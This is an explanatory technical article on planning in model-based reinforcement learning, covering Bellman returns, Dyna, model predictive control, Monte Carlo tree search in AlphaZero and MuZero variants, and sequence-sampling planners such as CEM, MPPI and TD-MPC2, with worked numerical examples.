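# Planning over predicted future states in reinforcement learning, and how safety constraints enter the search

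## Choosing by long-run outcomes instead of immediate reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions in an environment and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. The environment can be a board game, a simulated robot or a chemical plant. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, which often means passing up the action with the highest immediate reward. A chess player may do well to give up a queen, and a cleaning robot with a nearly flat battery does better to stop and recharge. An agent can find such choices by planning, which means predicting where different courses of action lead and picking the one with the best long-run reward. Designers can add safety constraints to this search by having the agent reject any course of action that it predicts will lead to harm, such as a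 collision.

### Rewards, returns and values

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which has four main parts:

- a set of states s, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s.

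"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Whether this holds depends more on how the state is described than on the world itself. A photograph of a flying ball is not a Markov state, because it doesn't show where the ball is heading. A description that includes both position and velocity comes much closer. Robots and game-playing programs often have only camera or screen images, so they must estimate the state from what they have observed so far.

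The quantity that the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards scaled down:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Any γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. This total is also roughly the number of future steps that significantly affect a decision.

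A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network. The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from that state if the agent goes on following the policy:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The E stands for an average over everything left to chance. A value function is an estimate of this quantity for every state. Because today's return is just the next reward plus γ times tomorrow's return, values obey the same relation:

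Vπ(s) = E[rₜ + γVπ(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s]

This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It defines the value of a state as the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows.

Suppose action A gives a reward of 5 now and nothing afterwards, while action B gives nothing now and 10 after three steps. With a discount factor of γ, A's return is 5 and B's is 10γ³. B is better at γ = 0.9, where its return is 10 × 0.729 = 7.29, but worse at γ = 0.7, where its return is only 3.43. The two returns are equal when γ³ = 0.5, which is near γ = 0.794.

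The environment and the agent's ability to predict are the same in these cases. When the designer sets γ to 0.7, the agent takes the 5 even if it predicts the 10 perfectly. How much the agent values future rewards is separate from how well it can predict them, though the two are easily confused.

### Two routes to the far-sighted choice

Suppose γ is 0.9, so that B is the right choice. An agent can learn to choose B without predicting anything, which researchers call model-free learning. Suppose B leads through three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and the 10 arrives on leaving s₃. After every step, the agent sets its estimate for the state it just left to the reward it received plus γ times its current estimate for the state it reached. (Real algorithms move the estimate only part of the way.) If all estimates start at zero, the first trip down B changes only the estimate for s₃, which becomes 10.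 The second trip raises s₂ to 9, the third raises s₁ to 8.1, and the fourth raises B itself to 7.29. Until then A looks better, so the agent must sometimes try actions that look worse, or it will never make these trips. Once the estimates are right, the agent can choose B by looking up its estimates for A and B and comparing them.

The other route uses a world model, a learned predictor of the next state, and often the reward, given a state and an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives this as the narrow definition customary in reinforcement learning, and it is the useful one here. Other fields use the term for video generators and many other things, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is.

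In the example, one trip down B gives the agent data on every transition it needs. It can then use the model to simulate taking B from the present state. This produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted states with their rewards, which here are 0, 0, 0 and 10. The discounted total is 7.29, so the agent ranks B above A after one trip instead of four. This saving requires the model to learn the transitions correctly from a single pass, which is easy in a four-step corridor but hard in most other environments.

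No rollout can run forever. The planning horizon, h, is the number of steps that a planner predicts before it stops or hands over to a value function. Gao, Parr and Konidaris (2026), in *AMBI*, use a common form of the objective, which adds up the predicted rewards inside the horizon and lets a value estimate stand in for everything beyond it:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + γʰV(sₜ₊ₕ)

With h = 3, the rollout for B contains three zeros and ends just before the reward of 10. If the value function already gives V(s₃) = 10, the last term adds 0.729 × 10 and the agent still chooses B. If V(s₃) is still zero, the agent chooses A. Lengthening the horizon therefore makes the planner rely less on its value function and more on its model, whose errors tend to build up because each prediction starts from the previous one. Theorists have bounded the errors from both sources, but in practice people mostly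 choose h by trial and error.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) distinguishes the world model, which predicts the consequences of hypothetical actions, from the planner, which determines how to generate, evaluate and improve candidate action sequences. The planner's search budget is the number of simulations or sequences it evaluates per decision. The planner in that paper used 9 rollouts per decision, while the strongest competing method used 9,000.

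### Planning at the moment of choice and planning in the background

In decision-time planning, an agent searches with rollouts from its current state, picks an action, and usually discards the results. In background planning, it uses rollouts during training to improve a policy or value function, then acts from that without searching. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat both as the same kind of operation, which takes a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better according to the model. That policy may not be better in the real environment, because the model may be wrong.

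Decision-time planning requires computation before every action, which is fine in chess but awkward for a robot that must correct its balance many times a second. In exchange, all the computation goes into the current situation, and the agent can adapt at once if its goal changes. Background planning does computation that serves many later decisions, so the agent can act quickly. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) note that the resulting policy is brittle in situations unlike its training, as is usual with model-free learning, and that decision-time planning alone may not be enough when rewards are rare or the game is long.

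Alver and Precup compared background planning with decision-time planning on tasks that call for fast responses. Background planning did better when they used older, simpler versions of both. In the modern versions, decision-time planning did as well or better, which they attribute partly to improvements in the search and partly to the agent's ability to keep improving its policy at test time. The comparison dates from 2022 and used illustrative tasks, so it does little to settle which style is better for large systems.

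Most systems mix the two styles. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches before each move and also trains its policy to imitate the results of the search. AMBI, the system of Gao and colleagues, combines the styles more closely by applying a training method typical of background planning to a single decision. Before each action, it makes temporary copies of its policy and value function, trains the copies on rollouts from the current state, and acts with the improved policy. It starts again at the next step.

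### From dynamic programming to Dyna

In the 1950s Bellman developed dynamic programming, a family of methods that compute the best action in every state by solving the Bellman equation. In the corridor example, they work backwards from the reward, giving values of 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. These methods need a complete model of the task in advance, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state.

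Richard Sutton, then at GTE Laboratories, removed the first requirement with Dyna, a class of systems he described in 1990 and 1991. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* explains that a Dyna agent learns its world model as it acts. After each real step, the agent uses the outcome to update the model, the value estimates and the policy, and then takes a number of hypothetical steps inside the model. It learns from these with the same update rule it uses for the real step.

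Sutton tested this on a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. He varied only the number of hypothetical steps per real step, using 0, 10 or 100. With 100, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. With none, it improved far more slowly because, as in the corridor example, each trip added only one more correct step to the policy, counting back from the goal. The agent with 100 hypothetical steps also learned only the last step on its first trip, but halfway through the second it had an extensive policy, which reached almost back to the start by the end of that trip.

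He also changed the maze partway through. When a barrier closed the short path and a longer one opened, two of three Dyna systems found the detour after about 800 steps and the third got stuck. When a shortcut opened while the old path still worked, the only system to find it was one that gave itself a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. The other two kept following the old route because it still earned reward, so they never discovered that their models were out of date, a problem that still exists today.

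Dyna planned in the background. In *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, Sutton stresses that no planning comes between perception and action. A companion paper, *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, guarantees that the agent's actions will eventually be optimal, however much search the task requires. It also concedes that tasks too large for a table need learned approximations, which remain a significant limitation. This limitation affects almost all tasks of practical interest, though not Sutton's maze, which fitted in a table.

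### Replanning after every step

In the late 1970s, control engineers began developing their own form of decision-time planning, model predictive control, for industrial processes with many variables and hard limits on quantities such as temperature and flow. The controller observes the current state, searches for the best sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, executes only the first action, and repeats the process from the new state. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) places both fields in a single framework based on dynamic programming.

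The agent plans a whole sequence of actions but carries out only the first, because the full sequence is fixed in advance and can't adjust to what happens along the way, and because the model that produced it is a simplification. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual shortcuts: the controller solves the problem only for the current state, cuts the infinite future to a finite horizon, and typically replaces a random environment with a deterministic model. Replanning from each new observation keeps the resulting errors from accumulating.

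Suppose the agent takes the first step of B and finds that the 10 is now six steps away instead of two, but that a side exit pays 6 at once. After discounting, the 10 is worth only 10 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 5.31, so the new search picks the exit, whereas an agent following a fixed plan would have continued toward the 10. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that model predictive control often succeeds even with inaccurate models because it replans. It adds that designers can easily put constraints on the plan, which is a large part of the method's appeal for safety.

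Replanning has limits. An agent with a horizon of 3 and no value function at the end will choose A over B every time it faces the choice, because each search stops before reaching the reward of 10. Replanning also does little to correct an error that the model repeats. If the model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 behind some wall, every search will send the agent towards the wall. This is model exploitation, in which a planner selects actions that score well only because the model mispredicts their outcomes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model".

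### What different kinds of evidence can show

An agent that picks B may have predicted the 10, or it may have looked up a number it learned over four trips. Choosing the better long-run outcome is therefore weak evidence of planning, so researchers have had to look for stronger evidence.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that search by uniform random sampling can fail with high probability over longer horizons, even with a perfect model and value function. This is because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With ten actions to choose from at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences. The proof assumes uniform sampling, however, and practical planners use much better sampling methods.

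Experiments that turn search on or off are more informative about real agents. Hamrick and colleagues built versions of MuZero that used search only to compute training targets, only to choose actions during training, or for both and also at test time. Since the rest of the agent stays the same, a difference in score comes from the search. But the results cover one design on one set of tasks and may not carry over to a planner with a different model or search budget.

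A third approach is to execute the plans and compare the outcomes with the model's predictions. This is the most direct check for model exploitation, since a plan that exploits a model error looks excellent until someone executes it. When a network has no explicit world model, researchers can also look for predictions of future states in its internal activity. Finding them does not prove that the network uses them, so in stronger studies researchers alter the activity and check whether the behaviour changes to match. Systems in commercial use show that a method works in real conditions, but they rarely come with a controlled comparison, and companies choose which successes to publish.

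Safety must be measured separately from reward because an agent can earn a high return while doing a great deal of damage. Researchers often track harm with a signal called the safety cost and count violations, which are constraint breaches that occur in the environment. A plan can satisfy every constraint in the model and still cause a violation when the agent carries it out.

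## Tree search with a learned model

Tree search wastes much less computation than sampling action sequences at random, which mostly produces bad ones. Sequences that begin with the same actions share a path in the tree, so the program predicts each shared step only once, and it can spend less time on paths that have gone badly so far. Most game-playing agents of this kind use Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006. The name comes from early Go programs, which judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game. Later programs replaced the random games with a neural network's estimate of the position's value.

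### One simulation, from the root and back

The tree starts as a single node, the root, which stands for the present state. Every other node is a predicted state, and every branch is an action. For each branch the program stores the number of visits so far (n), the average return from those visits (Q) and a prior probability (P), which is the policy network's guess at how likely the action is to be the right one. A simulation then has four steps:

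1. Selection: starting at the root, the program repeatedly follows the branch with the highest score until it takes one it has never followed before.
2. Expansion: it predicts the reward and the state at the end of that branch, and adds the state to the tree as a new node.
3. Evaluation: the network estimates the value of the new state and gives a prior for each action available there.
4. Backup: the program returns to the root along the same path. For each branch it adds up the discounted rewards from there to the new node, plus the discounted value of that node, and averages the total into Q.

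In the corridor example, suppose the network correctly values s₃ at 10 but values s₁ and s₂ at zero. The first two simulations down B stop at s₁ and s₂ and return zero. The third reaches s₃, and the backup gives 9 to the last branch, 8.1 to the one before it and 7.29 to B. B's average is then 7.29/3 = 2.43, compared with 5 for A. B's average doesn't pass 5 until the seventh visit, because it still includes the two early zeros.

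Averaging position evaluations corrects old errors slowly, but it also reduces the effect of new ones. Classical chess engines use alpha-beta search, which passes up the value of the best line for each side, so a single badly overrated position can determine the result at the root. Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that averaging suits neural networks better because their errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree. Theorists have proved that UCT, a simpler variant, converges on the best action given unlimited simulations, but practical programs run from two to several hundred per decision.

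### Which branch to follow

The score in the selection step usually comes from a rule called pUCT:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here N is the number of visits to all actions at the node, n is the number of visits to the action being scored, and c is a constant that weights the second term. That term is a bonus for actions that the network favours and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search visits the action and grows slowly while the search visits others.

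With c = 1.25 and 16 visits so far, √N is 4, and three actions might score as follows:

| Action | P | Q | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.55 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The program explores B next. C's bonus nearly equals A's, although C's prior is one sixth of A's, because the search has tried C only once. Suppose the new simulation down B returns 0.50. B's average falls to 0.54 and its bonus shrinks, so its score drops to 0.76. A's score rises to 0.78 without any new information about A, so the next simulation explores A.

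This is a simplified form of the rule in MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). In the full rule, c grows with the number of visits, N, as 1.25 + log((N + 19,653)/19,652). The growth is tiny in practice, with c at 1.251 after 16 visits and 1.29 after 800. More importantly, MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. Without rescaling, the bonus would be negligible in a video game with rewards of thousands of points and overwhelming in one with rewards of fractions of a point.

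After the last simulation, the program chooses an action by visit count rather than by Q, because a high Q may rest on a single lucky visit. It can pick the most visited action or draw one with probability proportional to n^(1/T), where n is the action's visit count and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, action A in the table (with 10 of 16 visits) has a 63% chance of being chosen. At T = 0.25, the value MuZero reached late in its Atari training, the chance is 94%.

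### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), starts with a randomly initialised network and the rules of the game. It plays against itself, running 800 simulations before every move. For each position it stores the visit proportions, π, and later the result of the game, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The network takes in a position and outputs move probabilities p and a value v, and training reduces this loss:

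(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

The first term trains the value to predict the result, and the second trains the move probabilities to match the search. In the table, the network's prior was 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the visit proportions are 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625, so training moves some probability from C to A and B. In similar positions later, the search spends fewer simulations on moves like C and can search the others more deeply. Its visit counts become a better target, and the cycle repeats. Without the game result, which comes from the rules, the network and the search could converge on the same wrong evaluation of a position. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the priors at the root so that it sometimes tries moves the network gives a low probability.

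After 44 million games of self-play, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then a leading engine, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. The programs ran on very different hardware, so the match doesn't cleanly compare their search methods, but it does show that a good prior can make up for examining nearly a thousand times fewer positions.

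### Replacing the rules with a learned model

AlphaZero uses the rules inside its search to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero has no rules to consult there. It searches with a world model that it learns from experience, made up of three functions:

- an encoder, s⁰ = h(past observations), which turns recent board positions or screen images into a hidden state, a large array of numbers;
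- a dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), which takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state;
- a prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), which gives a policy and a value for a hidden state.

The superscript k counts steps inside the model. MuZero runs the encoder once per decision to create the root, then runs the dynamics and prediction functions at most once per simulation. It checks the legality of moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned not to suggest moves that never occur. The search can also continue past the end of the game, where the network should keep predicting the same value.

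To train all three functions together, MuZero takes a moment t from a stored game, encodes it, and feeds the next five actions that it actually took through the dynamics function. It then compares the predictions with what happened:

loss = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + a penalty on large weights

The sum runs from k = 0 to 5, and each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction. The targets are the observed reward u, the return z and the visit proportions π from the search that MuZero ran at that point in the game. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari games, it is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards and the search's value estimate ten steps later. Because the five steps form one computation, training uses an error at the fifth step to adjust the encoder and the dynamics function through every earlier step.

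Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in 2019 that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best model-free agent at the time. But MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester averaged 4,753 points. Rewards in that game are rare, and search can't lead towards a reward that the model has never learned to predict. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari results without deep search, so high scores on those games don't show that an agent needs it.

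### Why the hidden state need not resemble the screen

MuZero's hidden state only has to support correct predictions of rewards, values and policies. The loss never compares it with an observation. In the corridor example, the hidden state could be a countdown of 3, 2, 1, with no information about what the corridor looks like. Rollouts would still give rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the agent would still choose B.

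Researchers call this property value equivalence. In the simplest version of the definition, a model is value equivalent if any sequence of actions earns the same total reward in the model as in the environment. Such a model can ignore details like drifting clouds and flashing scoreboards, which a model that predicts whole screen images has to use capacity to represent.

Value equivalence is defined relative to a set of policies and a set of value functions. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, explain that a model is value equivalent if it gives the same k-step Bellman update as the environment (k steps of reward plus the discounted value afterwards) for every combination of policy and value function from these sets. They cite a proof that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the model's error in this sense, so reducing the loss to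 zero would make the model value equivalent. Planning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the equivalence holds for all deterministic policies, but MuZero trains on actions that its own policies chose, and its model is less accurate for policies that behave differently.

Training the model to predict observations as well doesn't seem to change much. When Hamrick and colleagues added a loss for this to MuZero, the model became slightly more accurate, but the agent behaved in much the same way.

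A value-equivalent model can treat the states before and after a chemical spill as identical if the spill has no effect on reward, and no search over those states can then avoid the spill. A designer who wants MuZero to avoid such harm therefore has to train the model to predict a safety cost too, or penalize the harm in the reward.

### Small search budgets

With few simulations, AlphaZero's search can choose worse actions than its network would alone, and training the network to imitate the search then makes it worse. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) give an example with three actions, which have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the network and true values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling an action from the network's probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search that uses its only two simulations to try the two most probable actions finds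 that both are worth 0, picks one and earns nothing. A network trained to imitate this search would learn to avoid the only good action.

To fix this, Gumbel MuZero draws a random number for each action from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. It adds this number to the logarithm of the action's probability and keeps the actions with the highest sums. This is equivalent to sampling actions according to their probabilities, without repeats. In the example, the good action has about a 49% chance of being one of the two kept. After the simulations, the program adds to each of the same sums a term that increases with the action's Q, then takes the action with the highest total.

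Reusing the random numbers ensures that the expected value can't fall below that of the network's own policy, provided that the Q values are correct. Without the Q term, the action with the highest sum would be a random draw from that policy. Adding the term can change the choice only to an action with an equal or higher Q. In the example, the expected value can rise from 0.2 to as much as 0.49.

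If there are more simulations than actions to test, Gumbel MuZero divides the simulations among the actions by sequential halving. With 200 simulations and 16 actions, it visits each action about three times and drops the worse half, then visits each of the remaining eight about six times, and continues until one is left. According to *MiniZero* (2023), visit counts from so few actions make a poor training target. Gumbel MuZero therefore builds its target from Q values. Actions that the search never tried receive the estimated value of the current policy, so they count as average.

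On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. The advantage shrinks as the number of simulations grows. With 400 simulations on the full 19×19 board, Gumbel MuZero performed as well as MuZero or slightly better.

### Many actions, chance events and scarce data

A tree search cannot list every action for a robot with 56 joints. Even with only three settings per joint, there would be about 5 × 10²⁶ combinations. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) describes Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions from the policy at each node and searches only among those. It also has to adjust the prior in pUCT, because actions with a high probability under the policy are already more likely to be sampled, and using the full prior would count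 that probability twice. If the actions come straight from the policy, the corrected prior is therefore nearly uniform across the samples.

In 19×19 Go, a search that sampled 50 of the 362 possible moves was nearly as strong as one that considered all of them. The same sampling method also controlled a simulated humanoid with 56 action dimensions, beating earlier results with less than a tenth of the experience. Each setting had only one training run, so these findings give little evidence of how much results vary between runs.

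MuZero's dynamics function predicts only one next state for each action, which doesn't suit games with dice. Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, introduced Stochastic MuZero, which splits each transition in two. The model first predicts an "afterstate", the situation after the agent's action but before any chance event, and then predicts the possible chance events and their probabilities. In the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, the afterstate is the board after the player's slide, and the chance event is the new tile that appears. The search can then plan a different reply to each event. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) combined this model with Gumbel search. The combination learned well with two simulations per move. Stochastic MuZero alone did not, but it matched the combination with 50.

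MuZero also needs a lot of experience, and its main Atari results took 20 billion frames. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches stored positions again with the latest network, which gives better training targets without new play. With 200 million frames, MuZero Reanalyze's median Atari score was 731% of the human tester's, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent trained on the same number of frames.

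EfficientZero, from 2021, cut the requirement much further. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes EfficientZero's main addition as a self-prediction loss, the squared difference between the hidden state that the model predicts and the one that the encoder produces from the next real observation. Even when rewards are rare, every transition supplies a full hidden state to learn from. This partly abandons pure value equivalence, since the hidden states must now follow the observations, though they still don't have to reproduce them. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to continuous control. With 50,000 to 200,000 interactions, it clearly outscored DreamerV3, a leading agent that plans in the background.

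### Descendants from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has changed both how the search runs and how its results train the network. Because MuZero adds one node at a time, it can't make full use of chips that do many calculations at once. *TransZero* (2025) replaces the step-by-step dynamics function with a transformer to expand many nodes in parallel. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) treats Gumbel search as a series of small policy improvements inside the tree that add up to a larger one at the root, and compares it with the older pUCT search in chess and 9×9 Go.

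Some of the strongest recent results in continuous control come from *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (November 2026). The paper attributes earlier difficulties to how most robot policies represent actions, which is as a bell curve with a mean and a spread for each joint. Search tries a few samples from the curve and trains the policy towards the best one, which tends to lie far from the mean. If value rises steadily in one direction and there are eight samples for a single joint, the best sample's squared distance from the mean averages about 2.4 times the variance. Training therefore moves the mean and widens the curve. In the experiments, the spread stayed high to the end of training, and the simulated robots moved jerkily.

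The new method, IGP, divides each joint's range into 31 bins and learns a probability for each bin. It uses the Gumbel trick to draw eight different bins per joint, combines them into eight whole-body actions and searches among these with 16 simulations. It then shifts probability towards the winning action's bins and their neighbours, keeps that action, draws seven new candidates and searches again. Bins limit precision, but the resulting loss of value has a known bound that shrinks as the number of bins grows.

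The authors built IGP on EZ-M, a 2026 version of EfficientZero that learns many tasks at once, and tested it on simulated dogs and humanoids, where the maximum score is 1,000. They compared it with EZ-M and with TD-MPC2, a planner that searches over whole action sequences:

| Task | TD-MPC2 | EZ-M | IGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, run | 229 | 406 | 613 |
| Dog, trot | 500 | 816 | 943 |
| Humanoid, walk | 628 | 779 | 912 |
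| Humanoid, run | 190 | 259 | 369 |

These are averages of the best score in each training run, so they overstate typical performance for every method. A controlled comparison is better evidence for the paper's explanation. The authors switched the bins back to a bell curve and kept the network, the candidates, the simulations and the two rounds of search the same. IGP scored 139 to 150 points higher than this version on all three humanoid tasks.

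On 14 harder tasks for a humanoid with hands, IGP achieved a normalized score of 0.743 with a network of 16 million parameters. BRC, a model-free method from 2025, reached 0.576 with about a billion parameters. But IGP trailed the strongest competitor at crawling, sitting and balancing, and BRC stayed ahead at sitting even when shrunk to IGP's size. A second round of search raised IGP's average score by 0.056, but four rounds brought no further gain, possibly because the candidates become too alike. IGP also picks the bins for each joint independently, which may produce poor candidates when joints have to move together. It has not yet been tested on a real robot.

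## Sampling action sequences and training a policy on imagined ones

A game tree saves work because different lines of play share moves. This saving is rare in robotics because the torque on a joint can take any value in a range. Two randomly drawn torques almost never match, so a tree built from them splits into separate branches at the root. Sampled MuZero and IGP avoid this by limiting each node to a handful of sampled actions.

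Most planners for continuous control search over whole action sequences instead of building a tree. This works because similar torques usually have similar results. If one sequence scores well, similar ones probably will too, so the planner can shift its sampling towards them. This doesn't hold in chess, where moving a rook one square further may lose the game. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) describe a sequence-sampling planner for robots and leave its extension to discrete actions as an open problem. They suggest that Monte Carlo tree search could replace it for those actions.

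### The cross-entropy method

The most common way to search over sequences is the cross-entropy method, or CEM. It keeps a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, for every action at every step of the plan, and improves these curves in a loop:

1. Draw a batch of action sequences from the curves.
2. Roll each sequence out through the world model and score it, for example by its predicted return.
3. Keep the best few sequences, known as the elites.
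4. Set each mean and spread to those of the elites.
5. Go back to step 1, for a fixed number of iterations.

The agent then executes the first action, or the first few, and plans again from the new state.

In a toy example, a robot has to push a puck along a line so that it stops 3 metres away. The plan is a single number a, the strength of the push, and a negative a is a push in the wrong direction. The model predicts that the puck will stop after a metres, and the score is −(a − 3)². The planner starts with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 2, draws six pushes per iteration and keeps three.

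| Iteration | Pushes drawn | Elites | New mean | New spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4, −1.0, 0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 3.4 | 1.2, 2.0, 3.4 | 2.20 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.9, 1.6, 2.1, 2.5, 2.9, 3.4 | 2.5, 2.9, 3.4 | 2.93 | 0.37 |

After 12 rollouts, the mean is 7 centimetres short of the target. The spread has shrunk too, so most pushes sampled in a third iteration would be close to 3.

Shrinking the curve makes the search efficient but can also end it too early. If the first batch misses the best region, the curve may narrow around a mediocre one. Averaging can also fail when there are two good answers. If good routes pass on both sides of a pillar, the elites may include some of each, and their average leads into the pillar. Later iterations usually settle on one side, because sequences near the average score badly.

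Real plans contain many numbers, so published search budgets are large. A comparison in *Representation World Model* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 300 sequences in each of 30 iterations for several planners that work from camera images, or 9,000 rollouts each time the agent plans. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats 9,000 as the full budget and finds that far smaller budgets often work as well.

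Drawing more samples is not enough to plan for complicated bodies. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (Wang, Darrell and colleagues, 2026) states that the number of samples needed for an effective search grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions times the length of the sequence. Its model of a human body takes 48 numbers per step, or 384 over eight steps. The researchers trained a policy to turn four target points in the camera image (for the pelvis, head and hands) into eight steps of joint movements, so CEM had to search over only the eight coordinates of those points. The resulting poses were 3.8 times closer to the goal than when CEM searched over the joints directly. The researchers calculated these poses from the chosen actions, without a physical robot.

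### Weighting by score, or following the slope

CEM gives every elite the same influence on the new mean. In the first iteration above, the push of 3.4 scored −0.16 and the push of 1.2 scored −3.24, yet they counted equally. Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, instead weights each sequence by its exponentiated score:

wᵢ = exp(τ(Gᵢ − G\*)) / Σⱼ exp(τ(Gⱼ − G\*))

Here Gᵢ is the predicted return of sequence i, G\* is the best return in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the weights favour high returns. With τ = 0.5, the pushes of 3.4, 2.0 and 1.2 get weights of 0.534, 0.351 and 0.115. The new mean is 2.66, compared with 2.20 under CEM. At τ = 0 the weights are equal and the result matches CEM's. At a very large τ the new mean is the best sample, which is risky if the model has overestimated that sequence's return.

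The original MPPI weights every sample. *Model Predictive Control with Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes the hybrid that the TD-MPC planners use, which keeps only the elite samples and then weights them.

Both methods use only the scores of the sequences they try. When the world model is a neural network, the planner can also calculate how a small change to each action would affect the score, then move all the actions in the direction that raises it. In the puck example, the slope of the score is −2(a − 3), which is 6 at a = 0. If the planner moves by a quarter of the slope each time, it goes from 0 to 1.5 and then to 2.25, using one rollout per update instead of six.

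Gradient-based planning seems to need much less computation than sampling, since a single calculation shows which way to adjust every number in the plan. But it follows the slope from one starting point and can stop at a minor peak, while a batch of samples covers more ground. The slope also has to be calculated back through every predicted step, which can make it erratic on long plans. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) compared gradient-based planning with CEM using the same world model and found that CEM did better. They suggest that extra constraints during training and planning might narrow the gap.

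### A learned value at the end of a short horizon

As in the corridor example, these searches miss any reward beyond the planning horizon unless they add a value estimate for the last predicted state. TD-MPC2 is the best-known planner that combines sequence sampling with such an estimate. "TD" stands for temporal-difference learning, the kind of step-by-step value update that raised the estimates in the corridor, and "MPC" stands for model predictive control.

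The agent has five networks:

- an encoder, which turns an observation into a latent state z, an array of numbers like MuZero's hidden state;
- a dynamics network, which predicts the next latent state from z and an action;
- a reward network, R(z, a);
- a value network, Q(z, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state z and following the policy afterwards;
- a policy network, which proposes actions.

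At each decision the planner looks for the means μ and spreads σ that maximize

E[R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γʰ⁻¹R(zₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) + γʰQ(zₕ, aₕ)]

where the average is over action sequences drawn from bell curves with those means and spreads. The planning horizon h is only 3. In each iteration the planner scores 512 sequences, 24 of which come from the policy network, and updates the curves with MPPI weights from the best 64. It does this six times, or eight for bodies with 20 or more action dimensions. Six iterations make 3,072 rollouts of three steps each. The planner never lets the spread fall below 0.05, and it starts from the previous decision's solution, shifted by one step.

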